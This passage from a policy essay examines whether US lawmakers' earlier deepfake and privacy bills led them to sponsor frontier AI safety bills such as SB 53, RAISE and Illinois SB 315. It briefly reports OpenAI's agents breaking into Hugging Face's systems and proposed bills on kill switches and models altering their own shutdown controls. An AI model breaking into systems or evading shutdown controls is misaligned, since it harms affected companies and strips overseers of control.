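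They had clearly considered catastrophic risk, and they proposed a different way to deal with it. They wrote that the federal government should control the physical tools needed to make biological or chemical weapons, to stop someone from making one with a model's help. They ranked the risk lower and doubted that SB 1047 would reduce it. Neither letter to the state legislators gives lack of time as a reason.

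In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) called the risks the bill addressed "very tangible" and denied that they were science fiction. His examples included new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banks. He pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and the federal standards agency NIST had all identified weapons risks from AI models.

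He also explained that Congress often combines many proposals into one package, while California takes bills one at a time, so no single bill has to solve everything. He listed nine other AI bills before the legislature, on subjects including sexual deepfakes, election deception and automated decisions, and said he supported his colleagues' work on them. This convincingly answers the charge that SB 1047 ignored present harms. His answer on evidence is weaker because it relied mostly on experts' expectations of what models would soon be able to do. Lofgren was asking for evidence of harm, which supporters of a law meant to prevent the first catastrophe can't offer.

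It is much harder to say whether earlier AI work caused the members to rank the risks as they did. Lofgren and Eshoo told Rivas that "extensive work on AI policy" had formed their views. They had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, supported places for testing AI at NIST, and worked to set up a national research resource. Lofgren's committee had held fifteen hearings since 2019 with a major focus on AI risks. Most of this substantial record is research policy, and none of the laws they name is a present-harm bill in the sense used here.

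If that work influenced them, it may have tied them to the Science Committee's way of judging proposals rather than to consumer harms. Lofgren's first detailed objection was that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She raised deepfakes and discrimination after a paragraph on missing standards and tests. A member who had spent years on privacy complaints would more likely have started with the victims.

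### Objections that don't depend on anchoring

Someone very worried about catastrophe could have written much of what is in the letters. Lofgren complained that SB 1047 made companies follow guidance from industry and NIST that did not exist yet. Without standard tests, she argued, a developer could not be confident that its model was safe, but could still be liable. Wiener replied that NIST had issued a detailed draft and that the largest developers had already promised to do similar testing. He added that lawmakers would never pass anything if they waited for complete standards.

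Lofgren also feared that liability for misuse would stop companies releasing the open, downloadable models that smaller businesses depend on, and that a compulsory "kill switch" would discourage anyone from building a product on a model. Wiener replied that the shutdown duty applied only to models still in the developer's possession. Lofgren and Eshoo still repeated the concern about open models in their later letter, after the Assembly had amended the bill, and added that the rules could entrench the largest companies.

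The members' objection to a state law is easier to read as a sign of anchoring, though they also gave practical reasons for it. Lofgren and Eshoo reminded Rivas that they had defended California's privacy laws against federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, but they now wanted the state to defer to Congress. Perhaps they thought consumer harm was a proper subject for state law and catastrophe was not. Their practical reasons were that Californians could still download a model released in another state, and that only the federal government could negotiate with other countries. Wiener replied that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks".

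Lofgren also warned that companies might leave California or withhold their models there, as Meta had recently withheld one in Europe. Wiener answered that the bill covered anyone who developed a large enough model and did business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its office. He had heard the same prediction about California's privacy law.

People with no record of helping deepfake victims made some of the same arguments. Government Technology noted that the members seemed to echo Meta and the investor Marc Andreessen. The technology trade group NetChoice and its co-signers objected in their *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Because a trade group can make the same argument, a lawmaker's use of it is poor evidence of how that lawmaker came to believe it.

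Lofgren and Eshoo also supported SB 1047's whistleblower protection, its public computing cluster for research, and the public reporting that Wiener had added by amendment. Reporting and whistleblower protection later became law in SB 53, so the two members had opposed one frontier bill while supporting much of what would go into the next. According to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to members who had asked for the veto and urged them to lead on whistleblower protection in Congress. The group evidently thought they might take up part of the frontier agenda.

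### Ro Khanna's change of position

Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, signed the August 15 letter, but his own statement that month was closer to the anchoring view than anything Lofgren wrote. In the statement, reprinted in Opportunity Now San Jose's *Silicon Valley Reps*, he said lawmakers should start with "the most immediate issue at hand", the labelling of AI-generated products. He put stronger privacy rules and antitrust law next, and did not list catastrophic risk. He appreciated the intention behind SB 1047, but thought it would be ineffective and would punish entrepreneurs and small businesses.

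In September 2026 he called for a ban on self-improving AI. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* reports that he thought a public appeal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development did not go "nearly far enough". Khanna also wanted liability or criminal penalties for companies whose systems break the law. By the end of the month he had shown CNBC a summary of a planned bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. As described by Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, it would:

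- ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own goals or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity;
- make developers get a licence from that agency to train and deploy models;
- put independent auditors inside every frontier lab;
- set standards for kill switches, with criminal penalties for employees who disable them.

All this goes well beyond SB 1047, which Wiener defended partly by pointing out that it required no licence. Khanna also seems to have changed his mind about whether lawmakers need evidence of a risk before acting on it. In 2024 he signed a letter that criticised a bill for its focus on "hypothetical existential risks". In 2026 he told NBC that self-improving AI was "something we don't have the capability to do right now", according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, and argued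 that governments should ban it before anyone built it.

Khanna's earlier interest in labels and privacy did not stop him from taking up catastrophic risk two years later, but it doesn't follow that the earlier work prepared him. He has claimed that his knowledge of technology helps. In a post quoted by Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, he wrote that the companies "know they can't gaslight me." But he represents Silicon Valley and could have acquired that knowledge without ever working on deepfakes.

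Other explanations for Khanna's bill are at least as good. He announced his plans after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems and a departing Anthropic researcher had issued a public warning. He told CNBC that he had based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, and wanted it to "give voice to the AI safety community". AI rules were also popular in several polls, according to Common Dreams, and there was an election in November.

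He was not alone. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes dozens of lawmakers in both parties promoting proposals to regulate AI models that September. So many lawmakers changing course in the same few weeks looks more like a reaction to news than a gradual effect of their earlier bills.

This doesn't refute the theory behind anchoring, though. Baumgartner and Jones expected a policy image to last for years and then change quickly, and two years of caution followed by a month of sweeping proposals fits that pattern. But if every lawmaker who stays with present harms counts as anchored, and every lawmaker who takes up frontier safety counts as having had a sudden change of image, the view fits any outcome and can't be tested. A more useful prediction would be that lawmakers with records on present harms take up frontier safety later than colleagues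 with no AI record.

Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar don't fit that prediction well. They led the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes. In September 2026 they were among the first senators in the rush, and hoped to advance a bill Klobuchar was preparing on nuclear and biological threats from AI. Two senators are too few to settle whether the prediction holds, but their work on deepfakes does not seem to have kept them from taking up these threats.

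### Lofgren and Eshoo's successor

Lofgren's position in 2026 is less clear. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, she praised the decision and said that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data" and come from the federal government, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). She could later decide that a frontier bill meets those conditions. After the 2026 election, she announced that she would seek to chair the Science Committee. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* reports that she named AI, quantum technology and fusion as her three priorities for legislation. The AI legislation could cover research funding, frontier safety or both.

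In June 2026 the committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte to put the federal AI standards office into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. A permanent office could help produce the tests that Lofgren said were missing in 2024. She could then support a frontier bill without changing her mind about what counts as good evidence.

Eshoo and Cárdenas left Congress in January 2025. Eshoo's successor, Sam Liccardo, represents much the same part of Silicon Valley, including Palo Alto. He told Saxena that his priority was catastrophic risk, including cyberattacks and systems that pursue goals their operators did not intend. Evidently, not everyone who represents Silicon Valley ranks the risks as Eshoo did. But Liccardo was speaking in September 2026, after the summer's incidents, and Eshoo might have said the same by then.

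### Consumer protection as a belief or a legal tool

The bills seem to support the anchoring view. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan conclude in their IAPP review of the 2026 state sessions that legislators "continue to deploy a consumer protection model", though in several forms. If most state lawmakers write AI bills this way, perhaps most think of AI as a consumer problem.

But the same review covers the frontier bills, and its conclusion applies to them too. Like many consumer laws, frontier laws rely on disclosure and fines. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe California's frontier law partly as a duty to share documents with consumers and enforcement authorities. A sponsor who wants to prevent an engineered pandemic can therefore end up with a bill that resembles a consumer protection bill.

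States also have few suitable tools besides consumer law. Their attorneys general already enforce it, their courts know how to apply it and their legislative staff know how to draft it. States can't control exports or negotiate a treaty with China, both of which are part of Khanna's plan. Some states are extending familiar law to cover both consumer harms and frontier safety. In Michigan, one bill would make AI developers liable for defective designs, as sellers of other products are, and another would impose frontier safety duties on them, including an outside audit.

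A state lawmaker who feared catastrophe would also have had good reason to present her bill as consumer protection if she feared that Congress would override it. For three years, the draft AI package that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would have blocked state laws on how developers build models. It would have left general state laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights in place, Saxena reports.

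## The view that background, advocates and events matter more than earlier bills

California Senator Scott Wiener had not led a bill on deepfakes, biased automated decisions or chatbots when he took up frontier risk in 2023. Two years later he sponsored the country's first frontier law. His career counts against the idea that lawmakers need to work on a present-harm bill first. It also suggests that those who did sponsor one first might have come to frontier risk anyway, because of their training, their district, the people who approached them or the news.

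### How selection can look like learning

If some trait makes lawmakers more likely to sponsor any AI bill, those who sponsor present-harm bills will tend to sponsor frontier bills more often than other lawmakers do, even when neither kind of sponsorship affects the other. Suppose 100 out of 1,100 lawmakers have technical training. Of those 100, 50% sponsor a present-harm bill and 20% sponsor a frontier bill. Of the other 1,000, 10% sponsor a present-harm bill and 1% sponsor a frontier bill. Assume also that, within each group, sponsoring a present-harm bill makes no difference to the chance of sponsoring a frontier bill.

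| Share who sponsor a frontier bill | Sponsored a present-harm bill | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Technical training | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| No technical training | 1 of 100 (1%) | 9 of 900 (1%) |
| All lawmakers | 11 of 150 (7.3%) | 19 of 950 (2%) |

In the bottom row, present-harm sponsors are more than three times as likely as their colleagues to lead a frontier bill. Anyone who saw only that row would probably conclude that the first bill had prepared these sponsors for the second. The numbers are invented, but people could misread real sponsors' records in the same way. Comparing lawmakers with similar backgrounds would avoid this mistake, but that is hard when there are so few frontier sponsors.

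### Wiener's record before SB 1047

California Target Book's *Scott Wiener* lists 243 bills that Wiener has led since entering the State Senate and 967 more that he co-authored. From 2021 until he introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, the bills he led were mostly about subjects such as housing, transport, health and drugs.

Wiener's closest bill to one on present AI harms was SB 210, on automatic licence plate readers. It would have required most public agencies to destroy the data within 24 hours unless a plate matched a police list, according to the California Air Resources Board. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill back and it died in 2022. SB 210 could count under a generous definition because it dealt with surveillance and privacy, but Wiener would have learned very little about the companies that develop AI models from a bill on how long the police may keep records. He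 was only a co-author of SB 362, a 2023 law on data brokers.

Other California lawmakers led the AI bills on present harms. Capitol Weekly's *Legislature considers bills to regulate AI decision making* describes two from 2023. Chris Ward's would have required the state to list the high-risk automated systems its agencies used, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's, which was much broader, covered automated decision tools. Wiener calls Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, "very knowledgeable". If lawmakers mainly came to frontier AI bills through work on present harms, she would have been a more likely sponsor than Wiener.

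### How he came to the subject

Wiener said in an October 2025 podcast, *Scaling Laws*, that SB 1047 resulted from conversations that began when people he trusted at AI labs and start-ups asked him to talk about AI safety (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He said that at a series of dinners and salons, they described the technology's promise but worried that only voluntary pledges restrained the labs.

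Scott Wiener's first AI bill, SB 294, was already a frontier AI bill. He published it in September 2023 as an "intent bill", an outline that can't move through the legislature but lets people comment. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to test them for safety risks, disclose their plans to the state and accept liability for foreseeable damage, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that he texted the link to venture capitalists and technology executives and heard almost nothing back. Target Book now lists SB 294 under a health insurance title, so a search for AI in the titles of his bills would miss it.

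It is less clear who drafted the text. Wiener's office says it consulted the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, on SB 294. A New York Times story reprinted in the NZ Herald reports that he created SB 1047 with input from the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group concerned with catastrophic risk. KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills* reports that he also said the bill drew heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Wiener had a lot of help, but these sources don't show that an advocacy group gave him a finished bill.

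Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's blog post, adds that someone asked the blogger's former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator. A few months later, she heard that he had taken her explanation to heart. The rest of the post relies on anonymous sources from the bill's side, so it calls for some caution, but the anecdote fits Wiener's account, in which personal conversations came before any bill.

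### What his district explains

When Frazier asked why he had picked AI, Wiener first mentioned that he represents San Francisco. He could easily meet people there who worked at the labs, and some of them later stopped him in the street to thank him for his work.

Lawmakers from districts close to the industry don't reliably sponsor frontier bills, though. Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress, opposed SB 1047, as did the Silicon Valley members who signed the 2024 letters. In 2023, State Senator Josh Becker, who represents part of Silicon Valley, proposed a working group to study AI rather than duties on developers. A lawmaker near the labs is probably more likely to hear both about catastrophic risk and from investors who think regulation would ruin them.

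Wiener also lost some of his supporters over the fight. He found it "exceptionally painful", although he believed the public supported him and told Frazier that polls showed close to 80% support. Astral Codex Ten gives a lower figure, 62% to 25%, from a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on. Either way, he seems to have had more support from the public than from the people who fund campaigns in San Francisco.

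### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked Stanford's Fei-Fei Li and two other experts to advise the state on AI. Wiener said two of the three had opposed his bill and one was more sympathetic.

Wiener introduced SB 53 before the experts had reported. It contained the two least controversial parts of the old bill: protection for whistleblowers and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Wiener said he would consider adding more after the report. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of this early version already lists the three outside groups that would support the bill to the end.

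The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report in June. In it, Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill but recommended more disclosure, better whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. They also argued that evidence for policy should include predictions and simulations as well as harms already observed. This was a useful reply to the complaint that SB 1047 rested on hypothetical risks, particularly because the governor had chosen the group.

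On July 9, Wiener announced amendments that put the recommendations into SB 53, according to Encode AI (2025), one of the groups behind the bill. SB 53 relies on disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue a developer whose model caused severe harm. Wiener ended one of his posts about the change with "No liability," according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

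Wiener clearly learned from an earlier AI bill which duties the governor and the companies would accept, but that bill was also about frontier risk. He might have learned some of this sooner from a deepfake law, but he managed without one.

### The groups behind the four bills

California's bill analyses name the outside groups that sponsor a bill, which makes the part they played easier to trace there than in New York or Illinois. SB 1047 had three such sponsors, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*:

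- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the lobbying arm that gave input on the bill. In the Astral Codex Ten post, the blogger guesses that it also provided some technical expertise.
- Economic Security California, a progressive group that wants the benefits of AI shared widely, brought CalCompute, according to the same post. The idea was not entirely new, since Wiener's office traces it to a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud.
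- Encode Justice, a youth organisation now called Encode, brought public support. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in the post, noted that it had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union, some of whom dismissed catastrophic risk altogether.

The California Legislature's floor analysis of SB 53 (2025) shows that Secure AI Project had replaced the Center for AI Safety's fund, while the other two groups stayed on. On the day Newsom signed the bill, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) called the signing the end of a "multi-year campaign" led by Wiener and the three groups.

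In New York, Alex Bores says he wrote the first draft of RAISE himself, although Encode worked closely with both sponsors. In Illinois, Scott Wisor of Secure AI helped shape SB 315, but Dougherty's report on the bill does not say which provisions Wisor contributed.

Encode had a part in three of the four bills, and Secure AI in two. The lawmakers had much less in common. Wiener had no real record on AI bills about present harms, Bores had one deepfake law and a technical career, and Andrew Gounardes had two laws on children and social media. The organisations are therefore a more likely common cause than a shared history of earlier bills. But this comparison covers only bills that had sponsors. If the groups also approached lawmakers who refused, those refusals would not appear in any bill record, and the advocates may look more persuasive than they are.

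### Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the clearest example of technical training as a cause. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, he entered AI contests as a teenager and studied the subject at Caltech and UCLA. He left UCLA after his master's degree because making video games on the side paid better, and he founded the game company FarSight Studios. He calls AI his "first calling" and traces it to a computer his father bought him when he was eight. His district, around San Bernardino, is far from the main AI labs.

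In July 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would set minimum safety requirements, license independent auditors and let the federal government pause a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Ted Lieu introduced another frontier bill the same day. Lieu has a computer science degree from Stanford and co-chaired the House task force on AI with Obernolte in 2024.

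Technical training seems to make lawmakers more willing to take on AI, but it doesn't determine which kind of bill they choose. Jerry McNerney, a mathematician in the California Senate, led a 2025 bill on employers' use of automated decisions. Wiener and Gounardes, who led frontier AI safety bills, are both lawyers.

Trahan worked on privacy legislation before the FRONTIER Act. In 2022 she introduced the House version of the DELETE Act, which would have let people make data brokers erase their personal information. She also proposed the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, which would have required the largest online platforms to assess the risks they created, a duty close to the one frontier laws place on AI developers. Of the sponsors discussed here, only Gounardes fits the learning view as well as she does.

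Trahan's committee seat is another possible explanation. She and Obernolte both sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles privacy and much of the legislation on AI. A member who wants to regulate technology companies there will encounter both subjects, whichever comes first. The main definitions in their proposal also came from the states. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), their June draft used the same threshold of catastrophic risk as California's law and the same revenue test for large developers.

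The two may also have needed each other, because he knew the technology and she had experience writing rules for technology companies and could bring in Democrats. If so, her privacy work prepared her to be a useful partner on a frontier bill without making her an expert on frontier models. This is a guess from their records, as neither has described the partnership this way.

Scott Peters, a California Democrat who had signed the letter against SB 1047, joined them in releasing the June draft. He may not have changed his mind much, since the letter had argued for federal rules and the draft would have replaced state laws on AI development with federal ones. Advocates tried to influence this part of the bill too. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. She was already working on frontier risk by then, so the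 campaign could affect only the bill's contents.

### Bills before and after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the dates below come from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

| Date | Measure | Lawmakers | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
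| November 15, 2023 | AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | John Thune, Amy Klobuchar | Introduced |
| June 4, 2026 | Great American AI Act | Obernolte, Trahan and four others | Draft for comment |
| July 2026 | *OpenAI's disclosure* | | |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan and four others | Introduced |
| July 23, 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | Introduced |
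| September 3, 2026 | Ban on "superintelligence" | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | Announced |
| September 9, 2026 | Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer, Mike Lawler | Announced |

The FRONTIER Act was in progress before the news about OpenAI, although it appeared in the same week and looks like a response. Obernolte and Trahan had published their 269-page draft seven weeks earlier, and Obernolte described the bill as "a long time in the making". The three state frontier laws also predate the incident, since the governor of Illinois signed the last of them on July 6.

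The incident probably improved the bill's chances. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that a bipartisan bill this serious would have been "a pipe dream" not long before. But he was describing a shift over several months, so a single incident shouldn't get all the credit.

The September announcements are better evidence that events can bring in new sponsors. Gottheimer and Lawler cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason for their bill, which would have NIST develop ways to find and control AI agents and issue guidelines for organisations that use them. This is much weaker than imposing a duty on frontier developers. Sanders and Casar went further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Both pairs made their announcements before Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his September 12 essay calling for slower AI development, so they weren't reacting to it.

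Announcing a bill also takes less work than negotiating it and getting it passed. The House had only the week of September 14 left before its break for the midterm elections, so members could announce a bill without having to negotiate it until after the elections. The senators who seemed closest to having a text, Klobuchar and Thune, were working with Ted Cruz to revise their 2023 bill. This evidence suggests that the incident did more to help lawmakers who already had a draft than to bring in new sponsors who would work to pass one.

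### Why advocates choose one lawmaker over another

Earlier bills could still matter even if advocates bring the idea and most of the text. A group with a draft will want a sponsor who can pass a difficult technology bill, and a lawmaker's name on an existing AI law is an easy sign of that. The first bill would then lead to the second even if the lawmaker learned nothing about AI from it. This may have happened with Gounardes, if Bores approached him because of his laws on protecting children.

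Wiener had hardly any record on AI bills, so the people who invited him to their dinners must have had another reason, perhaps his other work. His office mentioned his 2018 net neutrality law when it announced SB 294, and Astral Codex Ten describes him as unusually willing to take up new ideas. A reputation for passing contested bills, in a district full of AI researchers, could have appealed to them as much as a deepfake law would have.

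These explanations lead to different predictions:

- If lawmakers learn from present-harm bills, those who have sponsored one should take up frontier bills more often than colleagues with similar training, districts and contacts.
- If a first bill anchors them, they should do so less often, or later.
- If selection explains the pattern, the difference should disappear among lawmakers with similar backgrounds. Some should start with the frontier bill, as Wiener did.
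- If events matter most, new sponsors should appear in clusters after alarming news, whether or not they have worked on AI before.
- If a first bill mainly attracts advocates, its sponsor should get more offers of a frontier bill but be no more likely than anyone else to accept one.

Bill records don't show which lawmakers turned down an offer, so they can't be used to distinguish the first prediction from the last. Encode and Secure AI presumably know which lawmakers they approached and which ones said no.

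## How many frontier sponsors began with present-harm bills

Bill records show what sponsors of frontier bills had led before, but not which lawmakers turned one down. The table below lists nine state lawmakers who led a frontier bill, six of whom have records complete enough to classify. Three of the six had already led a bill about a harm from AI. A fourth had led laws on social media and children's data, and the other two had never led an AI bill. With numbers this small, the answer depends heavily on which earlier bills count.

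### Which bills are in the table

The starting list is IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026*, dated March 3, 2026. Its code F means that some of a bill's provisions apply only to foundation models, frontier models or other general-purpose systems. Fifteen entries have that code, counting a bill and its companion in the other chamber as one.

The code describes the model and not the danger, so some of the 15 have little to do with catastrophe. To stay on the list, a bill had to put safety, reporting or audit duties on developers because of catastrophic risk. Four entries dropped out:

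- New York's A768 is Alex Bores's bill on discrimination by automated decision systems.
- Connecticut's SB 5 covered many AI subjects. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reports that Connecticut enacted whistleblower protection for employees of frontier developers, but no duty to assess risks, report incidents or undergo audits. Counting SB 5 would add Senator James Maroney, whom AI Law Wiki's *News April 21 2026* (2026) names as its sponsor.
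- Virginia's HB 713 and SB 365, which IAPP treats as one entry, come from a state that Botero and Zweifel-Keegan do not list among those with new bills on catastrophic risk.
- Vermont's H 341 is a closer call. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe it as a mixture of foundation-model and automated-decision rules, and leave Vermont off the same list.

Three more bills bring the remaining 11 to 14. One is Illinois SB 315, which got its AI text only in May 2026, and another is a bill that California Senator Josh Becker announced that October. The third is Illinois SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed on February 4, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). It requires safety protocols and transparency reports, but a developer could comply by accepting the European Union's rules or by making an agreement with a federal agency. IAPP updated its tracker a month after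 SB 3444 was filed but didn't include it, so the tracker may have missed other frontier bills too. The tracker also leaves out bills that died in earlier sessions, such as SB 1047, so it would miss a lawmaker who tried once and gave up.

Even a complete list would be short, because few state AI bills address frontier models. A chart in Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) classifies 2.9% of its state AI bills as frontier or foundation model bills and another 5.4% as "AI safety". MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports "only a handful" of bills on catastrophic harm each session, out of thousands of AI-related bills.

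### The nine sponsors

The earlier-bills column lists only bills the lawmaker led before leading a frontier bill. A dash marks an entry not yet filled in.

| Lead sponsor | Frontier bill | Earlier AI or privacy bills | Technical background | Fate of the frontier bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Wiener (D), California | SB 53 | None on AI; SB 210, on licence plate readers (died 2022) | None; lawyer | Signed September 2025 |
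| Josh Becker (D), California | Frontier AI Safety Act | SB 362, on data brokers (2023); SB 942, on detecting AI content (2024) | — | Announced October 2026 |
| Alex Bores (D), New York | RAISE Act | Election-deepfake law (2024) | Computer science degree, technology career | Signed December 2025 |
| Andrew Gounardes (D), New York | RAISE Act | Two laws on social media feeds and children's data (2024) | None; lawyer | Signed December 2025 |
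| Mary Edly-Allen (D), Illinois | SB 3312, SB 3261, SB 315 | SB 1392, HB 2123 (2023); SB 2786, HB 4762, HB 4875 (2024) | — | SB 315 signed July 2026 |
| Daniel Didech (D), Illinois | HB 3506, HB 4705, SB 315 | — (co-sponsored HB 2123 in 2023) | — | SB 315 signed July 2026 |
| Bill Cunningham (D), Illinois | SB 3444 | — | — | Sent to committee February 2026 |
| Sarah Lightner (R), Michigan | HB 4668 | None found on AI; HB 4397, on judges' personal information (April 2025) | None; paralegal and farmer | In committee March 2026 |
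| Doug Fiefia (R), Utah | HB 286 | — | — | Withdrawn 2026 |
| Leads of Illinois HB 4799, Massachusetts S 2630, Nebraska LB 1083 and Tennessee HB 1898 | As named | — | — | Active in March 2026 |

Of the six lawmakers with known records, three (Edly-Allen, Becker and Bores) had an earlier bill about AI. Including laws on social media feeds and children's data adds Gounardes, for a total of four. Including any bill on personal information would also add Wiener, for licence plate records, and Lightner, for her bill to protect judges, so all six would count as having begun with privacy. It seems unlikely that a bill on judges' safety prepared anyone for frontier AI, but a researcher who coded bills by keyword could easily count it.

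Gaps in the data affect the count about as much as the definition does. Under the strict rule, three to six of the nine named sponsors could count as having begun with present-harm bills, depending on which bills Didech, Cunningham and Fiefia had led before. The four bills in the last row could change the count further.

### Mary Edly-Allen and Daniel Didech

Mary Edly-Allen has the longest known record on present AI harms of anyone in the table. On February 6, 2023, she introduced a bill to let people depicted in a deepfake sue anyone who knowingly distributed it, made it to share or asked for it without their consent (Illinois General Assembly, *SB1392*, 2023). Governor JB Pritzker instead signed a House bill on the same subject into law on July 28, 2023 (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Measure to crack down on harmful deepfakes signed into law*, 2023). Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz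 led that bill in the House, and Edly-Allen led it in the Senate (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status of HB 2123*).

In January 2024 she filed another bill on digital forgeries, worded much like her first (Illinois General Assembly, *SB2786*, 2024). She and Gong-Gershowitz also led two laws on digital copies of people. HB 4762 restricts contracts that let an employer replace a performer with a replica of their voice or image. According to MultiState's *Illinois Governor Signs Four AI Bills into Law*, such a contract has to describe the intended uses, and the performer needs a lawyer or a union. HB 4875 bans distributing recordings that contain unauthorised replicas. The Recording Academy (2024), which awards the Grammys, says it championed that law.

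Edly-Allen then filed two frontier bills on February 3, 2026. SB 3312 would have required large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents to the state's emergency management agency. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) also mentions "ILCompute", a public cloud computing resource. SB 3261 combined a public safety and child protection plan, whistleblower protection and outside audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) shows that the bill went to a panel on AI and social media within about two weeks.

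SB 3312 closely resembles California's SB 53, including its public computing cluster. Very little in it could have come from her deepfake bills, which let one private person sue another and required nothing of the companies that train models. The dates also suggest that she was following California and New York. Her first frontier bills came three years after her first deepfake bill, but only about six weeks after Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act.

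Her arguments are more consistent than her drafting. In 2023, according to Illinois Senate Democrats, she complained that "there are no consequences for bad actors" who make deepfakes. In 2026, according to the same source, she described AI as the "Wild Wild West" and wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". She also told a Senate committee that lawmakers could not repeat their approach to social media. Both times she based her argument on a lack of rules, but in the deepfake campaign she pointed to existing victims, and for SB 315 she argued for acting before there were any. She is a fairly good counterexample to anchoring, because after two years of work on nonconsensual sexual videos she had no evident trouble making a case for prevention.

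Daniel Didech, who led SB 315 in the House, took up frontier risk before Edly-Allen did. He was one of 26 representatives who cosponsored Gong-Gershowitz's deepfake bill, HB 2123, which is little evidence of interest in deepfakes. In 2025 he sponsored HB 3506, a full frontier bill. It would have required developers to publish a safety protocol, issue a risk assessment at least every 90 days and hire an outside auditor every year, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3506* (2025). The House sent it back to the Rules Committee on April 11, months before any state had a frontier law. PolicyRisk's *Artificial Intelligence Safety* lists him as the sponsor of HB 4705, the House companion to Edly-Allen's combined bill.

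HB 3506, an earlier frontier bill, already included the annual audit that sets the Illinois law apart. If an earlier bill helped lead to SB 315, it was more likely HB 3506 than the deepfake law. Wiener and Bores also drew on an earlier frontier bill, SB 1047, for SB 53 and RAISE respectively.

Dougherty reports that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audit requirement in committee, saying auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Legislators kept the requirement, which advocates had failed to get into the California and New York laws. Sponsors without a record on earlier bills might also have succeeded, because they would have had help from industry. OpenAI had told a Senate committee in April that it was open to states leading together, and Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, reports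 that industry lobbyists urged a de facto national standard.

At the signing, Didech argued that the harms were not theoretical. He cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack that used AI against a municipal water utility, according to Dougherty. Didech had no established record of leading bills on present harms, but he still justified the frontier law by pointing to harms that had already happened. He named medical care and education as subjects for later work, which would take him from frontier risk towards everyday uses of AI.

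Gong-Gershowitz and Edly-Allen offer a rough comparison because they led the same three laws on deepfakes and digital replicas. Edly-Allen also led SB 315, the frontier law, but Didech led it in the House. Two lawmakers with such similar records should have learned similar things about AI, so the deepfake laws alone don't explain why only Edly-Allen led SB 315. Gong-Gershowitz may have been busy, nobody may have asked her, or she may turn out to be the missing lead of HB 4799.

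### Josh Becker

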